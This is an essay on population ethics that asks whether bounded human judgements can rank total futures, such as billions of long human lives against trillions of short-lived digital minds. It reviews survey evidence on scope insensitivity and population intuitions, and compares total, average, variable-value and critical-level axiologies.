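# Can Bounded Judgements Evaluate Total Long-Run Futures Shaped by Advanced AI?

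## What would it take to judge a whole future?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many beings exist, which ones exist and how well they live. Its standard cases are fairly small in scale. Greaves's *Population axiology* mentions whether to have another child, and how to divide life-saving resources between the young, who may yet have children, and the old. Advanced AI could raise the same kind of question about the whole future.

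Suppose someone can steer towards one of two futures. In the first, ten billion humans live for about a thousand years each, healthy and on good terms with one another. In the second, there are ten trillion digital minds, which run on computer hardware and which anyone with enough hardware could copy exactly. Each runs for a week, enjoys its one task, and stops. Nobody else ever lives in either future. Which future is better?

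*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) discusses a similar contrast and points out that the verdict depends on the theory of value. A welfare level measures how good a life is for the one living it, with zero meaning neither good nor bad. In an invented example, 10 billion humans each have a welfare level of 200, and 10 trillion digital beings each have a level of 1. On total welfare, the digital future is better, at 10 trillion to 2 trillion. On average welfare, the human future is better, at 200 to 1. A third theory subtracts a fixed level from each life's welfare before adding up the results. If that level is 2, the digital future scores minus 10 trillion, which is worse than a future with nobody in it.

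The figure of 200 also assumes that extra years add less and less to a life's welfare, since a thousand years is about 52,000 weeks. If welfare rose in proportion to time lived, the human future would win on total welfare as well, by about 52 to 1.

### Grasping, ranking and predicting

A person who actually had to choose between futures would need to understand what each one contains, rank them once they are described, and predict which one a present act would lead to. People often treat these three tasks as one.

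Grasping a future means knowing how many lives it contains, of what kind, and what they are like from the inside. For digital minds, this is hard even when there are few of them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that uncertainty about whether AI systems have wellbeing may be permanent, because humans may never find out whether such systems can feel pleasure. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) raises the question of whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same person. If it is another instance, ten trillion copies could amount to far fewer than ten trillion people.

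Ranking futures starts from a complete description of each one. An outcome, or total future, is everything that happens from now on under one option, including every life that anyone lives. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and a population axiology covers outcomes that differ in who exists and how many people there are. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) compares complete possible histories that share the actual world's past, so he is not asking whether history as a whole has been worth it. Leaving the past out of the comparison is convenient, but if what counts is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, how well past people lived can affect which future is better.

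Most of the literature reduces each outcome to a list of welfare levels. Greaves explains that philosophers do this by holding other values fixed, such as desert or shared culture, without denying that they matter. This approach requires that it make sense to say one gap in welfare is twice as large as another, and anyone who adds up welfare also needs a zero point.

The empirical part is predicting, for example, whether a particular treaty or research programme makes the digital future more likely. Philosophers use "cluelessness" for the worry that nobody has an adequate basis for such judgements about total effects.

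Failure at one task does not imply failure at the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes a case in which Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus crashes and the teenager dies. Alice predicted the outcome wrongly, through no fault of her own, but she was right to rank the teenager getting home safely above the teenager dying. People can also rank futures they cannot fully grasp. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares a future of a trillion tortured people with one of a billion somewhat unhappy people. Nobody can picture a trillion people, but almost everyone would readily judge the first future to be worse.

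People also sometimes agree about the facts but rank futures differently. The philosopher David Benatar, whom Mogensen discusses, holds that it would be better if there were no more people. Someone could agree with Benatar about how much suffering an ordinary life contains and still think that life worth starting. The dispute over the philosopher Toby Ord's optimism is different because, as Mogensen notes, a pessimist can agree with Ord about how good the future could be but predict that humanity will waste that potential.

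The tasks do affect one another. Philosophers test axiologies against intuitions about cases, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. Someone who pictures the week-long minds as humans who die at seven days old may reject an axiology for the wrong reason. Mogensen responds by reasoning mainly about the animals that exist now, because people understand their minds reasonably well and can easily become confused when reasoning about very alien ones. This seems sensible, but it leaves out the minds that, on some views, will account for most of the future's value.

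People must do all of this work with limited imagination, information, computation and time. A bounded judgement is one that someone makes under those limits. The term echoes Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that in 1955 Simon proposed replacing the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. A local judgement compares only a limited part of two outcomes, such as their near-term effects or the people an option affects. All human judgements are bounded, but some are not local. For example, anyone who declares the digital future better because it contains more happiness is making a bounded judgement about the whole future.

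### Better, right and preferred

Judging one future better than another leaves open what anyone should do. *Value Theory* (Hurka, 2014) separates the theory of the right, which covers actions such as keeping promises and lying, from the theory of the good, which covers states of affairs. A state of affairs can be good or bad, but not right or wrong.

Ranking outcomes and judging acts can lead to different verdicts, as in a well-known case called Transplant. A surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, and nobody would ever find out. Five survivors look like a better outcome than one, but most people still think the operation is wrong. Consequentialism is the view that rightness depends only on consequences, so a consequentialist who wants to forbid the operation has to change the ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two ways to do this.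 The first is to count a killing as worse than a death, but this fails if the five are dying from attempted murders, since the operation would then reduce the number of killings. The second is to let the ranking differ between the surgeon and an onlooker, so that the surgeon can properly regard the world in which he kills as worse.

Non-consequentialists have an easier time here because they can accept that the world with five survivors is better and still hold that some acts are off limits. Similarly, the digital future might be better, but it might still be wrong to create it by starving the people now alive.

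Greaves argues that non-consequentialists should still care about the ranking, because limits on promoting the good cannot plausibly be so severe that the good never matters, though she notes that John Taurek and Philippa Foot disagreed. MacAskill adds that even a radical opponent will probably need some stand-in for "better" to condemn the trillion tortured lives. He also says the ranking doesn't require belief in objective moral facts, because an anti-realist can ask which future she would prefer after ideal reflection.

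Judith Jarvis Thomson raises a more basic doubt. She holds that a thing can be good for someone, or good as a member of some kind, as a good poison is, but never simply good. If so, "which future is better?" is incomplete until we add for whom, or as what kind of thing. Consequentialists reply that "good" also has an unqualified use, or that they mean good as a member of the kind "world". The second reply is probably enough to keep the comparison meaningful, although it leaves open what makes a world good of its kind.

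"Preferred" is different again. A person may prefer to drink what is in the glass because she thinks it is beer, when it is acid. People today might prefer the human future because they can picture it or hope to be in it, but neither reason makes it better. Moorhouse and MacAskill go further, arguing that a future could lose most of its potential value through a flaw its inhabitants never notice, even if everyone in it gets most of what they want.

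Value and preference may still be linked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis, on which X is better than Y if and only if reason requires people to prefer X. On this account, a poll of people's actual preferences would not settle whether X is better, because that depends on the preferences they ought to have.

### Pairs with no order

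An axiology's ranking of outcomes can be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs, neither outcome is better and the two are not equally good.

The usual argument for this possibility relies on small improvements. Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, which also seems wrong. The same argument applies to futures. Suppose that neither the human future nor the digital one seems better, and that every digital mind is then given one more pleasant minute. If this does not make the digital future better than the human one, the two were not equal to begin with.

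Philosophers disagree about what such cases show:

- Some think they show only ignorance. One future really is better, or the two are equal, and nobody knows which.
- Others blame vagueness. "Better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and it is indeterminate which relation holds.
- Ruth Chang thinks there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. For Rabinowicz, two things are on a par when reason permits preferring either one.

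If a judge can't rank two futures because of ignorance, more information or a cleverer judge might solve the problem. But if the ranking itself has gaps, even the best possible judge would fail to identify the better future, and it would be unfair to call a human unreliable for hesitating.

People can still make justified choices when their ranking of options has gaps. Under one standard rule, which economists and philosophers call maximization, an option is justified as long as no alternative is better. But the rule also permits a series of choices that leaves the chooser worse off. The clarinettist may switch to a slightly worse legal career, which is still not worse than music, and later to a musical career slightly worse than her first. A society that moved between incomparable futures one permitted step at a time could decline in the same way. John Broome thinks such a series is not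 irrational if the chooser disowns her earlier choice, but the society would still have declined.

### Why advanced AI makes the question practical

Philosophers worked out most of these problems using imaginary cases, and the literature on advanced AI discusses how similar cases could become real.

Software is quick to copy, so Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. They expect that, given enough hardware, humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people, so a mind could have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Owners might also delete older minds and replace them with newer ones, creating enormous numbers of short lives. More speculatively, they think designers could create minds capable of bliss or misery outside the human range.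 All of this assumes that suitably built machines could be conscious, or could matter morally in some other way.

Some experts expect the growth to be fast. The median estimate among forecasts collected in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) was that, within ten years of the first digital mind, such minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a trillion humans. That capacity includes the capacity to suffer. Mogensen reports that some people consider the whole prospect too speculative to take into account, and he takes no side.

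The other reason is that some decisions may be hard to reverse, which is known as lock-in. Moorhouse and MacAskill think, for example, that the first wave of settlement beyond Earth could claim essentially all the resources that will ever be within reach, and that it could begin within years or decades if AI drives explosive industrial growth. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay on what society should aim for during the transition to AI far more capable than any human, likewise holds that decisions in that period could set the course of the future indefinitely. These are conjectures, but the question is worth asking in advance even if they are uncertain.

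The first of two claims worth testing is that humans cannot reliably rank total futures. They can rank some, since the trillion tortured lives are an easy case, so the claim is interesting only for pairs like the one at the start, where each future has something in its favour. MacAskill says that people should assume they have "almost no idea" what the best achievable futures look like. This gives some support to a related claim, but it mainly describes a failure to grasp futures, and it would take a further argument to show that people also fail to rank them.

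The other claim is that people can make policy without ranking total futures. Consequentialists have long said something similar about individual acts. Overall value can be the standard for whether an act is right even if nobody uses it to decide what to do, just as golfers need not calculate the forces on the ball. Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering" would deal with urgent problems one by one, without any picture of the whole. *Viatopia* rejects that approach as too short-sighted for the arrival of advanced AI, but it also tries to avoid choosing a final destination.

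Whether people can rank total futures well is independent of whether policy needs those rankings. Even if people could rank them well, policy might not need their rankings. It would be troubling if policy needed rankings that people cannot make, because someone may still have to make decisions that are hard to reverse.

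## Can people grasp the futures they are asked to compare?

A future can be hard to grasp because it contains so many lives, or because those lives are unlike any that people know. Even a single digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person is difficult to imagine. Psychologists and economists have studied the difficulty with large numbers for decades, while philosophers have done most of the work on unfamiliar lives.

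### What two thousand birds are worth

Some of the best-known evidence about numbers comes from the aftermath of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Exxon expected governments to claim damages for wildlife that most Americans would never see. Such wildlife has no market price, so economists estimate its value by contingent valuation, which surveys people on how much they would pay to protect it. Exxon paid researchers to test whether the method is accurate.

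Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Respondents read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, and said how much they would pay for regulations to cover the ponds. One group read that the covers would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The amounts people offered did not rise with the number of birds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later quoted the averages as $80, $78 and $88. Desvousges recalled expecting the survey to pass such a simple test.

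In a companion experiment, 1,607 people put a price on a national programme to limit the damage from oil spills. They offered no more for a programme covering all spills than for one covering only small spills. Of those asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% agreed, but only 3% of those who named their own figure offered that much. This difference may be the more worrying result, since it suggests that many respondents had no stable value in mind.

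Psychologists use "scope insensitivity" for the tendency to value something about the same however much of it there is. Economists still argue about how general it is. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Richard Carson accepts that surveys can produce this result but denies that they typically do. He also points out that Exxon sponsored a volume of research critical of these surveys, and that several of the critics testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies. Another economist, Michael Hanemann, objected that the bird survey also described the deaths as percentages of the bird population (much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2%). Respondents who went by the percentages had little reason to notice a hundredfold difference in the number of deaths.

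Kevin Boyle, who worked on the original study, writes in his foreword to its second edition that shoppers can see the alternatives on the shelf, but each respondent in the bird survey saw one number and had nothing to compare it with. He cites later work by Foster and Mourato, who found more sensitivity to scope when respondents chose among several levels of a good.

The debate has since shifted to how much sensitivity is enough. In a 2012 review, Desvousges, Mathews and Train complained that a survey can pass the usual statistical test even if the amounts people offer rise far too little. They then tested whether the amounts people offer for the parts of a programme add up to what they offer for the whole. Whitehead (2024) was still disputing that work with them decades after the spill, and maintained that most of the "mistakes" they found in his analysis were standard practice. Jerry Hausman,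 a long-standing critic, called contingent valuation "hopeless" in 2012, according to an OECD overview.

Willingness to pay is not a ranking, and this matters more for judging futures. Someone with $80 to spare for birds might offer all of it in each version of the survey and still think it far better to save 200,000 than 2,000. Anyone who saw both numbers at the same cost would know which to choose. The flat answers therefore don't show that people misrank outcomes, but they do suggest that a valuation of one outcome alone may contain very little information about its size. Someone who rates the human future eight out of ten one day and the digital future seven out of ten the next has hardly compared them.

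### Side by side

The psychologist Christopher Hsee found that people may value two options in the opposite order when they see them together rather than separately. In a 1996 experiment, he described two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked like new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 for the smaller one or $20 for the larger one. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller one and $27 for the larger one.

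Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Once people can compare two dictionaries, the number of entries starts to affect their judgement.

A later experiment by Hsee is closer to population ethics. It compared a set of 24 intact pieces of crockery with a 40-piece set that contained the same 24 pieces, seven more good ones and nine broken ones. People who saw only one set offered about $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger. People who saw both offered slightly more for the larger. Those who saw only one set seem to have judged it by the condition of a typical piece, which ignores the number of good pieces.

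### Judging whole populations

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked people to judge entire imaginary civilisations. They ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants, all recruited online in the United States. Most of the experiments used a happiness scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with 0 for a neutral state.

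In one experiment, participants compared two civilisations that differed only in population, one ten times larger than the other. They rated their preference from 1 (the smaller) to 7 (the larger), with 4 meaning no preference. When everyone in both was happy, the mean rating was 5.1 for 1,000 people against 10,000, 4.3 for one million against ten million, and 3.7 for one billion against ten billion, so participants slightly preferred fewer happy people at the largest sizes. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. When everyone was unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilisation in every comparison, and more strongly as the numbers grew.

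These people clearly noticed size, unlike the shoppers in Atlanta, but we don't know what they were picturing. The instructions ruled out overpopulation and shortages, and Caviola and colleagues excluded anyone who rejected those assumptions. Several participants still worried about overcrowding in their comments. Some participants may have been judging a crowded planet instead of the civilisation in the question. Others may have thought that extra happy lives matter less when there are already plenty of them.

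Arithmetic was another obstacle. Participants compared 4,000 people at +60 with 6,000 people at +40, both of which total 240,000. They strongly preferred the smaller, happier group. Only 47% recognised that the totals were equal, and when asked to give the actual total, 35% were right for happy populations and 26% for unhappy ones. Participants who answered all the checks correctly had the same preference, so many of them probably cared about average happiness for its own sake and were not just miscalculating the totals.

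The researchers told some participants to follow their first gut reaction and others to think "long and hard", to test the effect of reflection. Everyone compared 1,000 people at +100 with a larger group at a lower level. The rating scale ran from 1 (choosing the higher average) to 7 (choosing the greater total). The mean ratings for happy populations were as follows.

| Larger group | Gut reaction | Reflection |
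|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Reflection moved people towards judging by total happiness, but not very far. A billion people at +50 have 500,000 times the total happiness of a thousand people at +100, yet even the reflective participants leaned slightly towards the thousand. Increasing the larger group from 100,000 to a billion hardly changed the ratings. Caviola and colleagues suggest that evaluability is part of the reason. A level of +90 is easy to judge because it is close to the top of the scale, whereas a total of nine million has no maximum to compare it with. A side-by-side comparison can therefore still favour whichever feature is easier to judge. The researchers also excluded 159 of the 622 people they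 recruited for this experiment for misunderstanding what level 0 meant, including 96 who thought it meant extreme unhappiness.

The last experiment produced the answers that are hardest to defend. One civilisation contained 1,000 people at −100. The other contained those 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90, which is also close to the worst life imaginable. Participants tended to say that the second civilisation was better, although it had all the suffering of the first and nearly as much again. Asked separately whether it is good or bad for such people to come into existence, participants on average said it was bad. About 35% of those in the unhappy version contradicted themselves in this way. The effect looks like the one in Hsee's crockery study, except that these participants saw both civilisations together. Telling them to think hard changed their answers about unhappy populations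 only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Asking about an act instead of an outcome also changes the answers. When participants imagined happiness like falling in love and suffering like torture, they wanted about three happy people for every unhappy one before they judged it better for the world to exist. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, people wanted roughly 100 to 1 when asked whether to push a button to create the world. The two answers can be consistent, because a person can set a higher standard for creating a world than for being glad it exists. But Caviola and colleagues, who saw the same pattern in preliminary studies, warn that some of the gap may come from how the questions were framed.

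David Reinstein, who summarised two evaluations of the paper for The Unjournal, which commissioned them, calls the paper a strong start but says it needs further work before anyone can be reasonably confident about population intuitions in general. That seems right. We also can't infer much about what a careful judge could do from people who spend a few minutes on an online survey, but their mistakes are worth knowing about because careful judges might make them too.

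### Forgetting the future

People may also leave most of a future out of the comparison without noticing. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second war prevents all the generations that could have followed.

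Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this by asking participants to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference between the first two or the last two was greater. Some participants got no further prompt. Others read either a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, or a description of that future as long, peaceful and better than today in every conceivable way. The table gives the share who thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater.

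| Participants | No prompt | Reminder | Wonderful future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | – | 95% |

The reminder roughly doubled the share in both samples of the general public, though participants could have worked out most of what it said for themselves. Many had apparently been comparing death tolls without thinking about what would come afterwards. As further support for this reading, the share in the British sample rose to 44% when the victims were zebras, probably because people felt less strongly about the individual animals and could attend to the loss of the species.

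The effect of the wonderful future is harder to interpret. Participants in that group were told that survivors would be far happier than people are today, which is a good reason to think extinction worse. But they were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, which the group without a prompt was not. Schubert and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups mainly to the quality of the future, but some of it may be due to the statement about knowledge and culture.

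Some people who chose the first gap may not be making a mistake. They might think that a long future will contain as much misery as happiness, or that it isn't bad if people never come into existence. The effect of the reminder shows that some participants had not considered the long run, but not how they ought to value it.

More recent work suggests that correcting the scale of a judgement may not change what people want done. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China, and in some studies named advanced AI among the possible causes. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another American sample ranked eight issues and on average put extinction sixth, behind healthcare,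 poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. These were different people answering different questions, but the contrast is what we would expect from Hsee's work, because almost any issue can seem like a top priority when people judge it alone.

In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked how probable extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become the top priority. The median answer was 20%. Some participants first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, which was meant to show how much bigger the loss of all humanity would be. Their median answer about extinction was 9.5%. But the two groups then divided limited resources almost identically between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education.

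Teaching another group to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences did no better. Most of them passed the practice questions after 10 to 15 minutes of training, but their priorities were practically identical to those of people who had no training, and the probability they required was about the same. These unchanged priorities are weak evidence that they failed to grasp anything. They may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, may already have reasoned in roughly that way, or may have understood it but cared more about people who are suffering now.

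### Lives from the inside

To multiply ten trillion lives by a welfare level, people must first estimate that level. They can draw on their own experience and on what others tell them when the lives are human, but they need some other source for lives of a kind nobody has led.

Full-information accounts of a person's good seem to offer a method. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that people test their desires by confronting them, vividly and repeatedly, with all the relevant available information. He counted the desires that survive as rational. In Peter Railton's version, from the 1980s, what is good for someone is what she would want her actual self to want if she knew everything relevant about her situation and made no errors in reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. If Lonnie knew that he was dehydrated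 and that milk is hard to digest, he would want his actual self to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for him.

Lonnie can learn the medical fact he lacks from a single sentence, but to choose between whole lives, the informed self would have to know what each life is like to live. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single judge could do this. Reports about a life will not convey what it is like to someone who has never had similar experiences. If the judge instead lives each life in turn, her memories of earlier lives change how she experiences later ones. A woman who has known only a strict religious community experiences it differently than she would if she remembered twenty years as a nightclub singer. If the judge forgets everything before each new life and recovers all her memories at the end, she will remember loving many incompatible things, with no guarantee that these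 memories will let her decide between the lives. Sobel also worried that such a well-informed being might look at an ordinary life much as people now look at severe brain damage, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati objected, in a paper published a year later, that how a life feels depends on the character of the person living it. A party, for example, feels different to a shy person than to an outgoing one. To appreciate every possible life, the judge would have to take on traits that no one person can combine. Even if she managed it, she might have changed so much that her opinion no longer had any authority over the person she started as. David Velleman had earlier criticised Brandt's demand for vividness. He argued that the same facts can be presented in words or pictures, from close up or from a distance, and that each presentation may move people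 differently. Full information does not determine which presentation to use.

Digital minds make these problems worse. A judge would have to lose most of her other concerns to know what it is like to live for a week and care about one task, but she needs those concerns to compare that life with a human one. She would have to gain new capacities to appreciate a mind with senses or emotions that no human has, and she might then stop being a recognisably human judge. John Stuart Mill thought we should rank two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both. Nobody has experienced both a human life and one of these, and if Sobel's and Rosati's arguments are right, there may be no coherent way to create such a person. Proposals to have AI systems follow the wishes of idealised people face the same difficulty.

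These objections are most serious for theories on which a life is good because an informed judge would want it. If welfare is just pleasure minus pain, an observer needs to know how much of each a life contains, whether or not she could come to want that life. She would still need some way to measure pleasure in an unfamiliar mind, which is hard but does not require anyone to live several incompatible lives.

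### Becoming a vampire

L. A. Paul raises a related problem that does not depend on an ideal judge. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire. The person's friends, who are already vampires, say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand what it is like. Paul argues that the person can't work out how much she would value being a vampire by imagining it, because only the experience would teach her what it is like. Becoming a vampire would also change what she cares about, so even if she could accurately predict that she would be pleased afterwards, she would still have to decide whether to trust her current preferences or the ones she would acquire.

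Paul thinks that many real choices have this structure, including the choice to have a first child. She suggests that people can decide based on whether they want to discover a new kind of life. This may be reasonable for a would-be parent, but it applies poorly to choices between total futures. Someone who helps to create ten trillion new minds out of curiosity will not find out what it is like to be one of them, and if the lives turn out to be miserable, it is those minds who will suffer.

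Philosophers have made two main replies to Paul. Elizabeth Harman argues that a childless woman can learn from other people's testimony that having children is usually good for parents, even if she cannot imagine what it is like. Richard Pettigrew suggests that a person who does not know how much she will value an experience should treat this like any other uncertainty. She can use evidence about people like her to assign a probability to each of several possible values, then take the average weighted by those probabilities.

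Both replies work fairly well for parenthood because there are many parents. They help less with minds that have never existed. A judge using Pettigrew's method would still assign probabilities to the possible welfare levels, but she would have almost no evidence for them, and two sensible judges could assign very different ones.

### Knowing without picturing

People can know things about a future without being able to picture it. Descartes observed that he could not picture a thousand-sided figure clearly enough to tell it apart from other many-sided figures, yet he understood perfectly well what it was. Similarly, a person who can't picture ten billion people can know that this is ten times as many as one billion, and that the result would be better if every one of them were better off and nothing else changed.

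Explicit principles of this kind can override a misleading impression. One is that adding people with terrible lives doesn't improve a world if everyone else's life stays the same. Most participants who preferred the larger miserable civilisation would probably accept that principle if they heard it stated, and many gave the corresponding answer when the question was abstract. Listing the people in each civilisation and crossing off the 1,000 common to both might have changed their minds.

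Arithmetic and side-by-side comparison can also correct simpler errors about size, such as treating a billion as roughly the same as a million or forgetting that a catastrophe affects later generations. They can't settle whether the total or the average matters. Some philosophers use findings about large numbers to discredit the intuition that a huge population of barely worthwhile lives is worse than a smaller one of excellent lives. But participants who did the sums correctly still gave weight to the average, so arithmetic errors can't fully explain views like this.

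A judge can sometimes also do without an exact welfare level. In the opening example, the humans at level 200 have a total welfare of 2 trillion, so the future with 10 trillion digital minds has a higher total if their average level is above 0.2. Someone confident that this average lies between 0.5 and 5 could therefore rank the two futures by total welfare.

A value of 0.2 is very small on a scale where the humans are at 200, and the judge has to place a mind that nobody has ever encountered on that same scale. If she can only narrow its value to between −0.1 and 5, the digital total could be anywhere from minus 1 trillion to 50 trillion. Small disagreements about one life therefore produce enormous disagreements about the future, and careful multiplication exposes them without reducing them.

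Testimony might narrow the range once such minds exist and can describe their lives. But designers who can make a mind enjoy its one task could perhaps also make it praise the task without enjoying it, and an outsider would need further evidence to tell the difference.

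## What are the main ways of ranking populations?

Someone who has overcome these difficulties and knows the welfare level of every life in each future still needs a rule for ranking the futures. If the same number of people exist in every future, ranking by total welfare and ranking by average welfare give the same order, because dividing every total by the same number leaves their order unchanged. The two rankings can differ only when the number of people varies. As Greaves points out, a theory that covers only fixed populations therefore leaves open whether to rank by total or average welfare.

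Three invented futures show how much the rankings differ. Future A has 10 billion lives at a welfare level of 80, future B has 1 trillion lives at level 1, and future C has 20 billion lives at level 60. Arrhenius explains in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that a population can include every life in a world's history or only those in a shorter period. Here, a population includes everyone who lives from now on. In the table, n is the number of lives in billions and w is their welfare level.

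| View | Value | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | n × w | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | C, B, A |
| Average | w | 80 | 1 | 60 | A, C, B |
| Critical-level, with a level of 5 | n × (w − 5) | 750 | −4,000 | 1,100 | C, A, B |
| Variable-value, one version | w × n/(n + 5) | 53 | 1 | 48 | A, C, B |
| Prioritarian, one version | n × √w | 89 | 1,000 | 155 | B, C, A |

Each future ranks first on at least one view. These simple formulas assume that everyone within a future is equally well off, and each view needs a more general formula when people's welfare differs.

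### Total welfare

The total view adds up everyone's welfare, w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, and ranks outcomes by the sum. It is attractive because a life worth living seems good, and more of a good thing seems better. An extra life at welfare level 60 adds 60 to the total whether ten other people exist or ten trillion. The view also gives a simple reason to think extinction would be terrible, which is that it would prevent an enormous number of good lives.

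The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of excellent lives there is a better one made up only of lives barely worth living. Parfit's original wording, reproduced in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and Tännsjö 2021), concerns populations of at least ten billion people, so future A is just large enough to count. On the total view, any population at level 1 is better than A if it has more than 800 billion members. Parfit once pictured such lives as free of suffering but containing nothing better than "muzak and potatoes".

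The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight responses to the problem, one of which is to accept the conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer do so, arguing that biases distort our intuition against it. Tännsjö also suggests that many people alive today may have lives only barely worth living. If he is right, life in future B would be more like ordinary life than it sounds.

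Another option is to change what the view adds up. Jacob Nebel and Teruji Thomas have revived the idea of giving each life two numbers, one for higher goods such as creativity and understanding, and one for simpler pleasures. The population with the greater total of higher goods is better, and simpler pleasures matter only when those totals are equal. If the lives in A contain higher goods and those in B do not, A is better however many people B contains. But a single life with a trace of creativity would also outweigh any number of lives full of simple pleasure. Mogensen points out that very good human lives might also outweigh any number of animal lives that are only slightly bad. He suggests that factory-farmed chickens might have lives like that, although many people think their lives are much worse.

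### Average welfare

The average view divides the total by the number of people, (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)/n. It appeals to people who think that how well people live matters more than how many people there are. The economist John Harsanyi arrived at it by asking which society a self-interested person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. She would pick A, where she is sure of 80. But this assumes she will exist whichever society she picks. If choosing A instead of C meant she might never be born, she would have a reason to care about the number of people too.

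The view also has strange implications when most people are miserable. In Parfit's case Hell Three, sadistic tyrants make almost everyone's life much worse than not existing, and truthfully promise that any new children will suffer slightly less than their parents. The view implies that having these children would make the outcome better, because it would raise the average. Most philosophers find this absurd, although many participants in experiments by Caviola and colleagues made a similar judgement about civilisations.

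The average view also has trouble with happy populations. Adding 10 billion people at level 60 to future A would lower the average from 80 to 70, even if it affected nobody else. Adding 1 billion people at level −20 would lower it only to about 71. The average view therefore implies that adding the billion miserable people would be better. This is an example of what philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion, the claim that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. Greaves thinks that the problems of the average view are at least as serious as the Repugnant Conclusion.

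### Variable value

Adding one good life seems to matter more if only ten people will ever live than if 100 billion will. Variable-value views, which Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng formulated in the 1980s, are meant to capture this. They multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises quickly at first and then levels off, so they resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

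The version in the table uses n/(n + 5), which is about 0.67 for 10 billion people and 0.8 for 20 billion, and never reaches 1. A population at level 1 therefore always has a value below 1, while A has a value of 53, so the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But the choice of 5 was arbitrary. If we use 20 instead, C ranks above A. If we use 4,000, B does too, and the order is the same as on the total view. It's hard to see how we could determine which number is right.

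For large populations, these views also imply the Sadistic Conclusion. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga study a broad class of variable-value principles and show that, given one mild technical condition, any that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Theodore Sider devised a theory that avoids both, but he meant it only as a counterexample. It ranks positive lives from best to worst and gives each one less weight than the one before. If Jim's welfare is 100 and Bob's is 20, moving 40 points from Jim to Bob would make things worse, because Jim's welfare counts for more. Hardly anyone believes that inequality is good in this way.

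### Critical levels

The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, c, from each person's lifetime welfare before adding, which gives (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c). Its defenders include Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert, David Donaldson and John Broome. A positive c prevents a huge number of barely worthwhile lives from outweighing A. It also gives a reason to prefer one long life to two shorter ones with the same total welfare. If c is 5, one life at level 10 has a value of 5, while two half-length lives at level 5 have a total value of zero.

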